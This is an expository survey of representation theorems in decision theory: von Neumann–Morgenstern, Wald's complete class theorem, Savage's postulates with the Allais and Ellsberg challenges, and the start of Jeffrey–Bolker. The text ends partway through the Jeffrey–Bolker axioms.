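# Deriving beliefs and goals from choice: the theorems of Wald, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker

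## Expected utility with known odds, and Wald's complete class theorem (to 1950)

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs and the utilities represent its goals. An observer sees only the agent's choices, and since the 1920s philosophers, economists and statisticians have asked which conditions on choice would be enough to show that an agent acts as if it had such beliefs and goals.

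Three theorems give the main answers. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the first between 1939 and 1950. Leonard Savage, also a statistician, published the second in 1954. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed the third between 1965 and 1967. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 result is the natural place to begin because it deals with the easier half of the problem, which is deriving the agent's utilities when the odds are already known.

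### Preferences over lotteries

A preference relation is an agent's ranking of options, written "A is at least as good as B". If B is also at least as good as A, the two are exactly equal for the agent; if not, A is better. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a holiday with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting stated conditions match the ranking that some numerical formula produces. For von Neumann and Morgenstern the options are lotteries, the formula is expected utility, and there are four conditions:

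- **Completeness:** the agent ranks any two lotteries, with one better or the two exactly equal.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and any third lottery C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in A's place.

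An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. The agent's preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The theorem does not apply to someone who cannot compare some of the options, because their preferences violate completeness. Being unable to compare a career in law with a career in music is different from finding them equally good. If the person found them equally good, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make them prefer law, and often it does not.

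The proof constructs the utilities from the agent's preferences, starting with 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. For any outcome M in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which M is as good as a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst. The proof sets u(M) = p. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries for which this chance is higher.

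In this construction, a utility is a probability taken from the description of an option, so it can't be obtained without known probabilities. A bet on a horse race is not a lottery in this sense, because the odds of each horse winning are not given, and the theorem implies nothing about what the bettor believes. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern assume objective probabilities and derive subjective utilities, whereas the betting arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti assume the utility of money and derive subjective probabilities.

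In the betting arguments, an agent names a price for a ticket worth $100 if some event happens, and an opponent decides who buys and who sells. An agent who thinks the event has a one-in-four chance should name $25, since any other price leaves it open to a bad trade. The method works only if each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent as the last.

In a 1926 paper, Ramsey had already described how to avoid that assumption and derive both probability and utility from preference. He began with a proposition N whose truth the agent does not care about in itself. Suppose the agent prefers A to B. If the agent finds "A if N, B if not" exactly as good as "B if N, A if not", then N has probability 1/2 for that agent. Gambles on N can then be used to compare differences in utility. The agent finds "A if N, D if not" exactly as good as "B if N, C if not" just when the utility of A exceeds that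 of B by as much as the utility of C exceeds that of D. Once utilities are known, other probabilities can be calculated from preferences. Suppose outcomes X, Y and Z have utilities 10, 4 and 0, and the agent finds Y for certain exactly as good as "X if it rains, Z if not". Then rain has probability 0.4 for that agent. Ramsey listed axioms but only sketched the proof, and Savage later gave the first full derivation of probability from preference.

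### Wald's decision problems

Wald set out to build a general theory of estimation and hypothesis testing, not to infer anyone's beliefs. He wanted standards for judging statisticians' methods that did not depend on a prior opinion about the answer.

A decision problem in Wald's theory starts with a set of states, each a way the world might be, specified in every respect that matters to the decision. The agent does not know which state is true, but it makes an observation and knows the probability of each possible observation in each state. It then takes an action and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the state. A decision rule assigns an action, or a random choice among actions, to each possible observation. The risk of a rule d in a state s, written R(s, d), is the average loss from following d when s is the true state.

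Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who is either ill or well. A test comes out positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the well. Leaving an ill patient untreated costs 10, treating a well one costs 1, and the other two cases cost nothing. Four rules do not randomise:

| Rule | Risk if the patient is ill | Risk if the patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 0 | 1 |
| Treat after a positive test | 1 | 0.2 |
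| Never treat | 10 | 0 |
| Treat after a negative test | 9 | 0.8 |

The last rule is worse than the second whether the patient is ill or well. One rule dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it, and here the first three rules are admissible. A set of rules is a complete class if every rule outside it is dominated by a rule inside it, so an agent who considers only the rules in a complete class loses nothing.

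So far, the comparison has not used the probability that the patient is ill. A prior is a probability distribution over states before any observation, and a rule is Bayes-optimal if it has the lowest expected risk under some prior. For the doctor, "never treat" is optimal when the prior probability of illness is at most 1/46, following the test is optimal between 1/46 and 4/9, and "always treat" is optimal from 4/9 upwards. No prior makes the fourth rule optimal. The rules that survive Wald's test are thus the ones that are Bayes-optimal, and the complete class theorem shows that this match does not depend on the particular numbers in the example.

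### The proof for finite problems

With finitely many states, observations and actions, one direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose d is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, and some rule d′ dominates it. Then R(s, d′) ≤ R(s, d) in every state, with strict inequality in at least one. If we multiply each inequality by the prior probability of its state and add them up, the result is strict because every state has positive weight. So d′ has a lower expected risk than d, which contradicts the optimality of d. Hence d is admissible. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference*, gives the same argument for a continuous range of states, with the strict improvement on an open set of them.

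If a prior gives some state zero probability, a rule that is optimal under it can be dominated. For example, an agent certain of state 1 is indifferent between a rule with risks (5, 0) and one with risks (5, 3), although the first dominates the second. But if only one rule is optimal, that rule is admissible even with zeros in the prior, since any rule that dominated it would do at least as well under the prior and so would also be optimal.

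The other direction is more surprising because it produces a prior for an agent who wasn't assumed to have one. The decision theorist Abram Demski (2018) gives the usual geometric proof in *Complete Class*.

1. With n states, the risks of a rule are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Let S be the set of all such points. S is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because a randomisation between two rules has the corresponding average of their risks.
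2. Let v be the point of an admissible rule d, and let Q be the set of all points that would dominate v: no coordinate is higher than v's and at least one is lower. Q is convex too. Since d is admissible, Q and S have no point in common.
3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface fits between two convex sets that do not meet. (In two dimensions it is a line.) In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, such that the weighted sum of coordinates is at least as high for every point of S as for any point of Q.
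4. No weight is negative. If wᵢ were, one could choose points of Q with ever lower i-th coordinates, and their weighted sums would rise past those of S.
5. Points of Q lie as close to v as one likes, so no point of S has a lower weighted sum than v.
6. Divide the weights by their total. They now add up to 1 and form a prior, and by step 5 the rule d has the lowest expected risk under it.

The slope of a surface represents the beliefs. In a finite problem, every inadmissible rule has an admissible rule that dominates it. Such a rule's point is the one with the smallest sum of coordinates among the points of S that are nowhere worse than the inadmissible rule's, since no point of S can dominate it. The admissible rules therefore form a complete class, and so do the Bayes-optimal rules, which gives the theorem its name.

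### What one choice reveals

Step 1 relies heavily on randomisation. Demski illustrates this with three actions in a problem with two states and no observations. Their utilities in the two states (higher is better) are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the other actions dominates (2, 2), since each gives only 1 in one of the states. Yet (2, 2) doesn't maximise expected utility under any prior. If the first state has probability p, the action (10, 1) has expected utility 1 + 9p and (1, 10) has 10 − 9p, and the larger of these is never below 5.5.

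Neither (1, 10) nor (10, 1) dominates (2, 2) alone, but a random mixture of them can. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 5.5 in each state, and so dominates (2, 2). Any coin that picks (10, 1) with a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 would also dominate it. An agent who takes (2, 2) therefore passes up an option that is better whichever state is true, at least if expected value is the right way to value the coin toss.

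An agent that takes (10, 1) reveals only that its p is at least 1/2, since the action is optimal when 1 + 9p ≥ 10 − 9p. The choice is compatible with a probability of 0.5, with 0.99 and with certainty. Only an agent that chooses to randomise between the two extreme actions reveals an exact figure, p = 1/2, because the two are tied at that probability.

Even that figure depends on the utilities. Doubling every payoff in the second state makes the three actions worth (2, 4), (1, 20) and (10, 2). The same choices remain admissible, since dominance compares payoffs only within a state, but choosing (10, 1), now (10, 2), requires p to be at least 2/3. The separating surface fixes only the product of probability and utility scale in each state, so one can be raised and the other lowered without changing behaviour. Wald can derive a probability because he takes the losses as given, along with known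 probabilities for the observations and for the coin. (Demski's essay also outlines ways to weaken these inputs.) Von Neumann and Morgenstern do the reverse, taking probabilities as given and deriving utilities. Wald's theorem also assumes less than theirs, since the agent need not rank all the rules but only pick one that is not dominated.

### Priors with zeros

The first half of the proof assumes that the prior gives every state positive probability, whereas step 4 of the second half shows only that no weight is negative, so some weights could be zero. Can one always choose a prior without zeros?

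In a finite problem, the weights can all be positive. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, state this result for finitely many states and all mixtures of finitely many rules. A short proof uses linear programming, the theory of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Because v is admissible, the largest total improvement Σ(vᵢ − sᵢ) among points s of S with no coordinate above v's is 0. The duality theorem of linear programming then gives finite numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that Σ(1 + λᵢ)(vᵢ − sᵢ) ≤ 0 for every s in S, including those with some coordinates above v's. So v minimises the weighted sum with weights 1 + λᵢ, which are all at least 1.

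With infinitely many actions, an admissible rule can be optimal only under a prior that gives some state probability zero. Suppose a forecaster states a probability q of rain and loses q² if it stays dry and (1 − q)² if it rains. Always saying 0 is admissible, because it is the only forecast with no loss in dry weather. But under a prior probability p of rain the best forecast is q = p, so saying 0 is optimal only if p = 0. The same can happen with infinitely many possible observations. Suppose a statistician must decide whether a reading comes from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one of the same width centred on 1. Always answering 0 is admissible, because it is the only rule that never errs when the curve is centred on 0. But under any prior that gives the other curve a positive probability, the best answer after a high enough reading is 1.

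Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that in a closed and bounded convex set with finitely many coordinates, every admissible point is a limit of points that are optimal for weights without zeros. For example, the forecaster's forecast of 0 is the limit of forecasts of 1/n, each of which is optimal for a rain probability of 1/n. The theorem does not by itself guarantee that the admissible point is optimal for a prior without zeros, but this does follow when there are finitely many rules to mix. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) give the argument in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, a paper on welfare economics in which people take the place of states and welfare weights take the place of priors. With finitely many rules, S is a polyhedron. The points that are optimal for positive weights make up whole faces of it, there are finitely many faces, and each contains its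 own limits. Every admissible point is therefore itself optimal for some set of positive weights.

Che and colleagues also give the exact condition for convex sets in general. It uses an enlarged set, formed by adding to S every point that is at least as bad in all states as some point of S. Every admissible rule has a zero-free prior if and only if each admissible point is optimal under some weighting whose optima in the enlarged set are all admissible. The forecaster who says 0 fails this test, because the risks (0, 1) are optimal only under the weighting that puts everything on dry weather, and the inadmissible point (0, 2) is also optimal under that weighting.

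Such rules can be treated as Bayesian if the agent may consult a sequence of priors, each breaking the ties left by the last, with every state receiving weight by the end. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, prove that the points optimal in this sense are exactly the admissible ones, and that the sequence can be replaced by a single weighting with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. If rain has an infinitesimal probability ε, a forecast of q has expected loss q² − 2εq + ε. For every ordinary q above 0, this is more than ε, the expected loss of forecasting 0. The forecaster who says 0 therefore acts like someone who thinks rain is possible but has a probability smaller than any ordinary positive number.

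### Infinitely many states

Infinite problems may have no admissible rule. If the available actions are the numbers above 0 up to 1, and the loss is the number itself, then half of any action is always better. Wald therefore imposed strong conditions of compactness and continuity, which keep the sets of states, actions and rules from being unbounded or missing boundary points. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, point out that estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error, one of the most familiar problems in statistics, fails those conditions.

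If a single observation x has variance 1 and the mean is estimated to be x, the risk is 1 whatever the true mean is. This estimate is admissible but not Bayes-optimal. Under a normal prior with centre 0 and variance K, the best estimate is x shrunk towards 0, Kx/(K + 1), and its expected loss is K/(K + 1), which is less than 1. As K grows, the best estimate approaches x without reaching it. Statisticians responded by widening the notion of a Bayes rule. Wald and later Lawrence Brown showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. Others allowed "improper" priors, which spread an infinite total weight evenly over the whole line and so are not probability distributions.

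The converse fails, because a limit of Bayes rules can be dominated. In 1956 Charles Stein considered estimating several normal means at once, with the squared errors added together. Estimating each mean by its own observation is a limit of Bayes rules, but Stein proved that another rule dominates it when there are three or more means. In 1961 Stein and Willard James gave an explicit rule that does so by pulling all the estimates towards a common point. For three means that all equal 0, pulling towards 0 cuts the risk from 3 to 2, and the rule reduces the risk at least slightly wherever the true means lie.

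The theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell also weakens when there are infinitely many coordinates. In *ABB theorems*, Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024) constructed a convex set in the space of square-summable sequences with an undominated point that no strictly positive weights support. Such weights also support no other point of the set within distance 1 of it, so the points they do support cannot approximate it in the ordinary sense of distance.

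Infinitesimals restore the match between admissibility and optimality under a prior here too. Duanmu and Roy use a slightly weaker standard than admissibility, under which a rule fails only if some other rule beats it by at least a fixed margin in every state. They prove that a rule meets this standard if and only if, under some prior that may use infinitesimal probabilities, its expected risk is within an infinitesimal of the best possible. Duanmu and colleagues then prove a result for admissibility itself. If the agent may randomise among the available rules, a rule is admissible exactly when it is optimal among the ordinary rules under a prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. They assume neither compactness nor continuity. Their proof uses mathematical logic to treat the infinite problem rigorously as if it were finite, then applies the finite theorem,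 which provides a prior that gives no state zero probability.

The resulting beliefs can be strange. Suppose a statistician estimates a single normal mean by the observation x itself. If the prior variance K is infinite in this enlarged number system, the expected loss of x exceeds the best possible by 1/(K + 1), which is infinitesimal, so x passes Duanmu and Roy's test. But the same prior gives only infinitesimal probability to any range between two ordinary real numbers. On this reading, the statistician acts as if almost certain that the true mean lies outside every such range.

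## Savage's theorem: probability and utility from preferences among acts (1954)

In the revised edition of his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) starts from an agent's preferences among acts and derives both a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence. He assumes neither the known odds that von Neumann and Morgenstern need to derive utilities nor the known losses that Wald needs to derive a prior.

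### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelette, and you come in to finish it. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
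| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, as in Wald's theory, and the agent has no control over which one is true. An event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so each row of the table is one act. If the cook isn't sure whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage uses four states instead of two. If a ruined omelette would lead to a choice between toast and a restaurant, he splits the first act in two.

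Taken to the limit, this method has the agent choose a plan for its whole life in a single decision. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, and thought no one could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. He intended the theory for "small worlds" like the kitchen, though he could not give a general rule for choosing them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that later Bayesians forgot this restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to choose in every situation.

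### The seven postulates

Savage used his postulates mainly as people use logic, to catch inconsistencies in their own decisions. He knew that the postulates describe actual behaviour only roughly. In the second postulate, (f, B, h) is the act that gives the consequences of f if event B happens and those of h otherwise, and ≽ means "at least as good as".

- **P1:** The agent ranks all acts, completely and transitively.
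- **P2, the sure-thing principle:** If two acts agree outside B, it makes no difference to their ranking what they agree on there. In symbols, (f, B, h) ≽ (g, B, h) if and only if (f, B, k) ≽ (g, B, k).
- **P3:** The agent ranks consequences in the same order whatever event it learns of, leaving aside events it treats as impossible.
- **P4:** Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
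- **P5:** At least one consequence is better than another.
- **P6:** If f is better than g, then for any consequence x one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that putting x in place of either act's consequences on any one of them leaves f better.
- **P7:** If f is at least as good as every consequence that g might give, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds with "at most as good", and within any event.

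P3 and P7 involve comparisons of consequences, but the agent's preferences are among acts. Savage defines these comparisons using constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. One consequence is better than another if the agent prefers its constant act to the other's.

### From preferences to probability

The proof first uses P2 to define preference given an event. An act f is at least as good as g given B if the agent ranks f at least as high as g once both are changed outside B so that they agree there. P2 ensures that the ranking is the same however this change is made.

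This implies the informal principle that P2 is named after. Savage imagines a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it even if he doesn't know who will win. To prove this, let f be buying, g not buying, and h buying only if the Republican wins. f and h differ only if the Democrat wins, and buying is better in that case, so f is better than h. h and g differ only if the Republican wins, and buying is better in that case too, so h is better than g. By transitivity, f is better than g.

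P3 then requires the agent to rank consequences the same way within every event that matters to it. The agent therefore prefers a prize to nothing whichever of these events occurs, so its bets can reveal which events it finds more likely. If it would rather win $100 on rain than on a coin landing heads, it considers rain more likely than heads. P4 guarantees that its choice would be the same if the prize were $5.

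The resulting ranking of events behaves as a ranking by probability should. In particular, if A and B both exclude D, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or D" is at least as likely as "B or D". Savage left the proof to the reader, and Mayo-Wilson writes it out in *Notes on Savage's Foundations of Statistics* (2014). A bet on A and a bet on B both lose if D happens. Changing them to bets on "A or D" and "B or D" makes both win if D happens and changes nothing else. By P2, this leaves the preference between the two bets unchanged.

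A ranking with these properties still need not match any numerical probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with only five states in 1959, as Gaifman and Liu note in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2017). P6 guarantees a match by supplying events as unlikely as one needs, which can serve as a measuring scale.

For example, ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, or cells. If the agent finds a bet on any one cell exactly as good as the same bet on any other, the cells are equally likely for that agent, so each has probability 1/1,024. If, for the same prize, the agent would rather bet on rain than on 300 of the cells, but would rather bet on 310 cells than on rain, its probability of rain lies between 300/1,024 and 310/1,024, or about 0.293 and 0.303. With twenty tosses there are 1,048,576 cells, and similar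 comparisons can fix the probability to within a millionth.

The agent in this example happens to have a coin it considers fair. In the general proof, P6 has to supply the cells. Savage divides an event into two parts and a remainder, where the remainder is small enough that adding it to either part makes that part at least as likely as the other. He then moves pieces of the remainder into the two parts, so that what leaves it each time is at least as likely as what stays. After infinitely many steps the two parts are equally likely, and further divisions produce as many equal cells as one wants. The probability of rain is the limit, as the cells become finer, of the share of cells that are together no more likely than rain. (Gaifman and Liu found a way to avoid the infinite step, which lets the theorem cover cases with only countably many events.)

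Applied to preferences given an event C, the same construction yields the usual formula for conditional probability, in which the probability of B given C is the probability of "B and C" divided by the probability of C. Savage did not require the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events to add up to the probability of their union. He knew of no argument that breaking this rule is unreasonable, and he thought it natural to speak of picking a number from all the integers with each equally likely, which breaks the rule because each integer has probability 0 and the whole set has probability 1.

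### From probability to utility

Once events have probabilities, every act with finitely many consequences corresponds to a lottery. Savage proves that the agent is indifferent between two acts if they give the same consequences with the same probabilities, whichever events produce them. He then shows that the agent's preferences over these lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, using the sure-thing principle to prove independence and P6 to prove continuity. Their theorem then gives the utilities, and P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences.

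In the kitchen, give the six-egg omelette utility 1 and the ruined one utility 0. Suppose a five-egg omelette is exactly as good for the cook as a bet that gives the six-egg omelette on 768 of the 1,024 cells and the ruined one on the rest. Its utility is then 768/1,024, or 0.75. If washing a saucer takes 0.05 off either omelette and the cook does not mind wasting an egg, the three acts have these expected utilities when the egg is good with probability p:

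- Bowl: p
- Saucer: 0.95p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 + 0.25p
- Throw away: 0.75

Throwing the egg away is best if p is below 0.2, using the saucer is best if p is between 0.2 and 14/15, and using the bowl is best if p is higher. Choosing the saucer therefore reveals no more about the cook's beliefs than a single choice does in Wald's theory. Savage can find p exactly because his agent also ranks bets on the egg against bets on the coin.

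The theorem fixes the probabilities completely and the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. It also implies that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Savage and the mathematician Peter Fishburn discovered this only after the first edition of Savage's book, to Savage's surprise. Suppose utility had no upper limit. Let f be an act that gives a consequence with utility at least 2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Now shorten f so that it gives a consequence of utility 0 if the first n tosses all land tails. The shortened act has expected utility of at least n, and by P2 and P7, f is at least as good. Since this holds for every n, f is better than every consequence. Next, improve what f gives when the first toss is heads to get a new act f′. By P3, f′ is better than f. But f is better than every consequence that f′ might give, so by P7 f is at least as good as f′, which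 is a contradiction. A symmetric argument gives the lower limit.

Strictly speaking, the postulates exclude the squared-error losses common in Wald's estimation problems, because these losses grow without limit. Savage regarded them as convenient approximations that are harmless when very large errors are improbable enough.

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, derive expected utility for acts with finitely many consequences without going through lotteries. They replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out infinitely many non-overlapping events that are equally likely and not impossible. The second requires that if improving an act throughout some event would change it from worse than another act to better, then improving it on a suitable part of that event would make the two acts equally good. Their version covers some problems with finitely many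 states, such as bets for a single prize on n equally likely states, whereas P6 requires infinitely many states.

### Ranking impossible acts

The omelette table lists three acts, but its two states and six different consequences allow 36 functions from states to consequences, and Savage's agent must rank all of them. Adding the ten coin tosses raises the number of states to 2,048, and the number of functions then has 1,594 digits.

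Many of these acts make no causal sense, such as one that yields a six-egg omelette whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, could imagine no behaviour that would show someone had chosen this act. This is awkward for Savage, who wanted decisions between acts to settle what an agent prefers, without appeal to introspection. He did allow asking people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and he thought this was the right way to check one's own consistency. But a question about an impossible act is harder to answer than one about an unlikely bet. Gaifman and Liu point out that the cook must both imagine the impossible outcome and weigh it on a par with the real possibilities.

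They show that the theory needs far fewer constant acts. For acts with finitely many consequences, two constant acts that are not equally good are enough, for example receiving nothing and receiving $100 whatever happens. We can then find the utility of a six-egg omelette by comparing two acts. One gives the omelette if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. The other gives $100 on only part of the event "the egg is good" and nothing otherwise, with the part chosen so that the agent finds the two acts equally good. If the egg is good with probability 0.8 and that part has probability 0.2, the omelette has a quarter of the utility of $100. The agent never has to consider making a good omelette from a rotten egg, but must still rank every act that can be made by combining pieces of existing acts, which is a vast number. Jeffrey and Bolker avoided the impossible acts altogether by having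 the agent rank propositions.

Suppes also separated postulates of rationality from postulates about the structure of the situation, counting P5 and P6 as structural and the other five as requirements of rationality. In his example, a bread distributor must decide how many loaves to order without knowing whether it will rain. The distributor has few options and few states to consider, and Suppes was reluctant to call him irrational for that. Savage answered worries about P6 by saying that anyone can add a coin to the problem. Suppes found it misleading to build the coin into the states of nature when the distributor believes the coin has no effect on the weather. Adding the coin makes P6 easy to satisfy only if the agent has preferences about all the extra bets that come with it.

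### Utilities that vary with the state

An agent that meets every postulate may have beliefs that differ from the probabilities the theorem assigns. Suppose it gives stable prices probability 1/3 and high inflation 2/3, and values money twice as much when prices are stable. An act that pays x under stable prices and y under inflation then has expected utility (1/3) × 2u(x) + (2/3) × u(y), which equals (2/3) × [u(x) + u(y)]. An agent that gives each state probability 1/2 and values money equally in both would rank all such acts in the same order. Savage's theorem assigns each state probability 1/2, although the first agent believes the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3.

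This case satisfies both P3 and P4. More money is better in both states, as P3 requires. P4 holds because money is worth twice as much under stable prices whatever the amount, so the size of the prize never changes which event the agent would rather bet on. The probabilities in the theorem are unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. The same trade-off between probability and utility scale arises in Wald's theorem.

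Savage himself saw that what counts as a consequence in a small world, such as owning a convertible, is really an uncertain prospect whose value depends on things the small world leaves out. He proved that the derived probability of an event is its true probability multiplied by the prize's value given that event and divided by the prize's average value. The two probabilities agree if the prize is worth the same whichever event occurs, as is plausible when the events are draws in a lottery that has no other bearing on the agent's life. Savage thought the danger of being misled was remote, but he could find no practical test for it and called this "ground for caution".

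Savage's remedy for varying utilities is to describe consequences more fully. In another of his examples, someone going to a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and would prefer the suit unless the picnic turns out to be away from water. This seems to violate P3. Savage answers that the real consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, and that their ranking need not change with the location. Likewise, one could replace $100 with what it will buy. But fuller descriptions worsen the problem of impossible acts, because the agent must now consider a constant act that yields a refreshing swim even at a picnic with no water nearby.

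### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the agent chooses first between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

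Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. In each case they take the bet with known odds, 30 in 90 for bet 1 and 60 in 90 for bet 4. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. The choices also violate P2. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if the ball is yellow, as do bets 3 and 4, and the two pairs differ only in the size of that payment.

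Savage had already met a similar challenge from the economist Maurice Allais, in which all the odds are known. Like many people, Savage at first preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences conflict with P2. Savage then pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, and the other 11 offer the same two options in both choices. He decided he would take the sure $500,000 on those 11 tickets, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error.

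The same reasoning applies to the urn. If the ball is yellow, the choice within each pair makes no difference. If it isn't, both pairs offer the same choice between red and black. Someone who picks red in the first pair and black in the second is basing that choice on what yellow pays, even though the choice matters only if yellow isn't drawn.

The choosers can answer that the payment on yellow changes what they know about their chances. Adding it to a bet on black turns unknown odds into known ones, while adding it to a bet on red does the opposite. P2 requires judging a bet one colour at a time, which one cannot do if it is reasonable to care whether the odds are known. According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, some who took this side, including Ellsberg, William Fellner and Cedric Smith, supported the new subjective approach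 to probability but could not understand why Savage insisted on its strict form.

Savage accepted that anyone who keeps such preferences after careful thought must give up or modify the principle. His defence therefore depends on people changing their minds when they see the conflict, as he did. Many do not, and in *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) concludes that one cannot defend the postulates independently of the evidence about how people choose, because Savage's case for them relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. On Shafer's view, people construct their probabilities and preferences when they analyse a problem, and an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy to a gambler's problem in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be convincing for rain and a thousand coin sequences, but the dispute over Ellsberg's urn is about whether to treat black and yellow like colours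 with known odds.

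## The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem: preferences among propositions (1965–1967 and later)

Savage's agent must rank every function from states to consequences, including acts that nobody could perform. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey removed this requirement by treating acts, states and consequences all as propositions, such as "I take an umbrella", "it rains" and "I get wet". The agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true, and Jeffrey called a proposition's value on the resulting scale its desirability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, he set the desirability of a proposition that is bound to be true at 0, because it is no news.

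### Desirability as an average

One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that even the value of a swim depends on what else might happen, such as getting cramp. Jeffrey's formula takes this into account. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

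Suppose swimming without cramp has probability 0.18 and desirability 10, and swimming with cramp has probability 0.02 and desirability −20. The desirability of swimming is then (1.8 − 0.4)/0.2 = 7. This is the average of 10 and −20 with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities of the two cases given that the agent swims. Desirability is therefore expected utility given that the proposition is true. One can divide "swimming with cramp" further, according to whether the swimmer drowns, and so on without end. So no proposition corresponds to one of Savage's consequences, whose value does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

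An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The formula uses probabilities given the act, so the agent doesn't need to find states that its choice leaves unaffected. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss a smoker deciding whether to quit. In Savage's theory, lifespan can't serve as the state because smoking changes it, so the state has to be something like the body's susceptibility to smoke. In Jeffrey's theory, the smoker can reason about lifespan directly.

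### The axioms and Bolker's theorem

The propositions must form a Boolean algebra: if A and B belong to it, so do "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". The agent ranks all of them except the impossible one. Ethan Bolker also assumed that the algebra is complete and atomless. "Complete" means that for any set of propositions in the algebra, even an infinite one, the algebra also contains the proposition that at least one of them is true. This is unrelated to the completeness of preferences. "Atomless" means that any possible proposition splits into two more specific ones, so none describes a world in every detail. Steele and Stefánsson note that one can always split a proposition by adding how a coin would land if someone tossed it. The agent must then rank propositions about the coin, but unlike Savage's agent, it need not consider bets on it.

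The preferences must meet four conditions:

- **Ordering:** the agent ranks the propositions completely and transitively.
- **Continuity:** if ever weaker or ever stronger propositions close in on A, and A is better than B and worse than C, then from some point on they are too.
- **Averaging:** if A and B cannot both be true and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is exactly as good as each.
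- **Impartiality:** suppose A and B are equally good, no two of A, B and C can be true together, and C is better or worse than A. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", the same holds with any other proposition that is incompatible with A and B in place of C.

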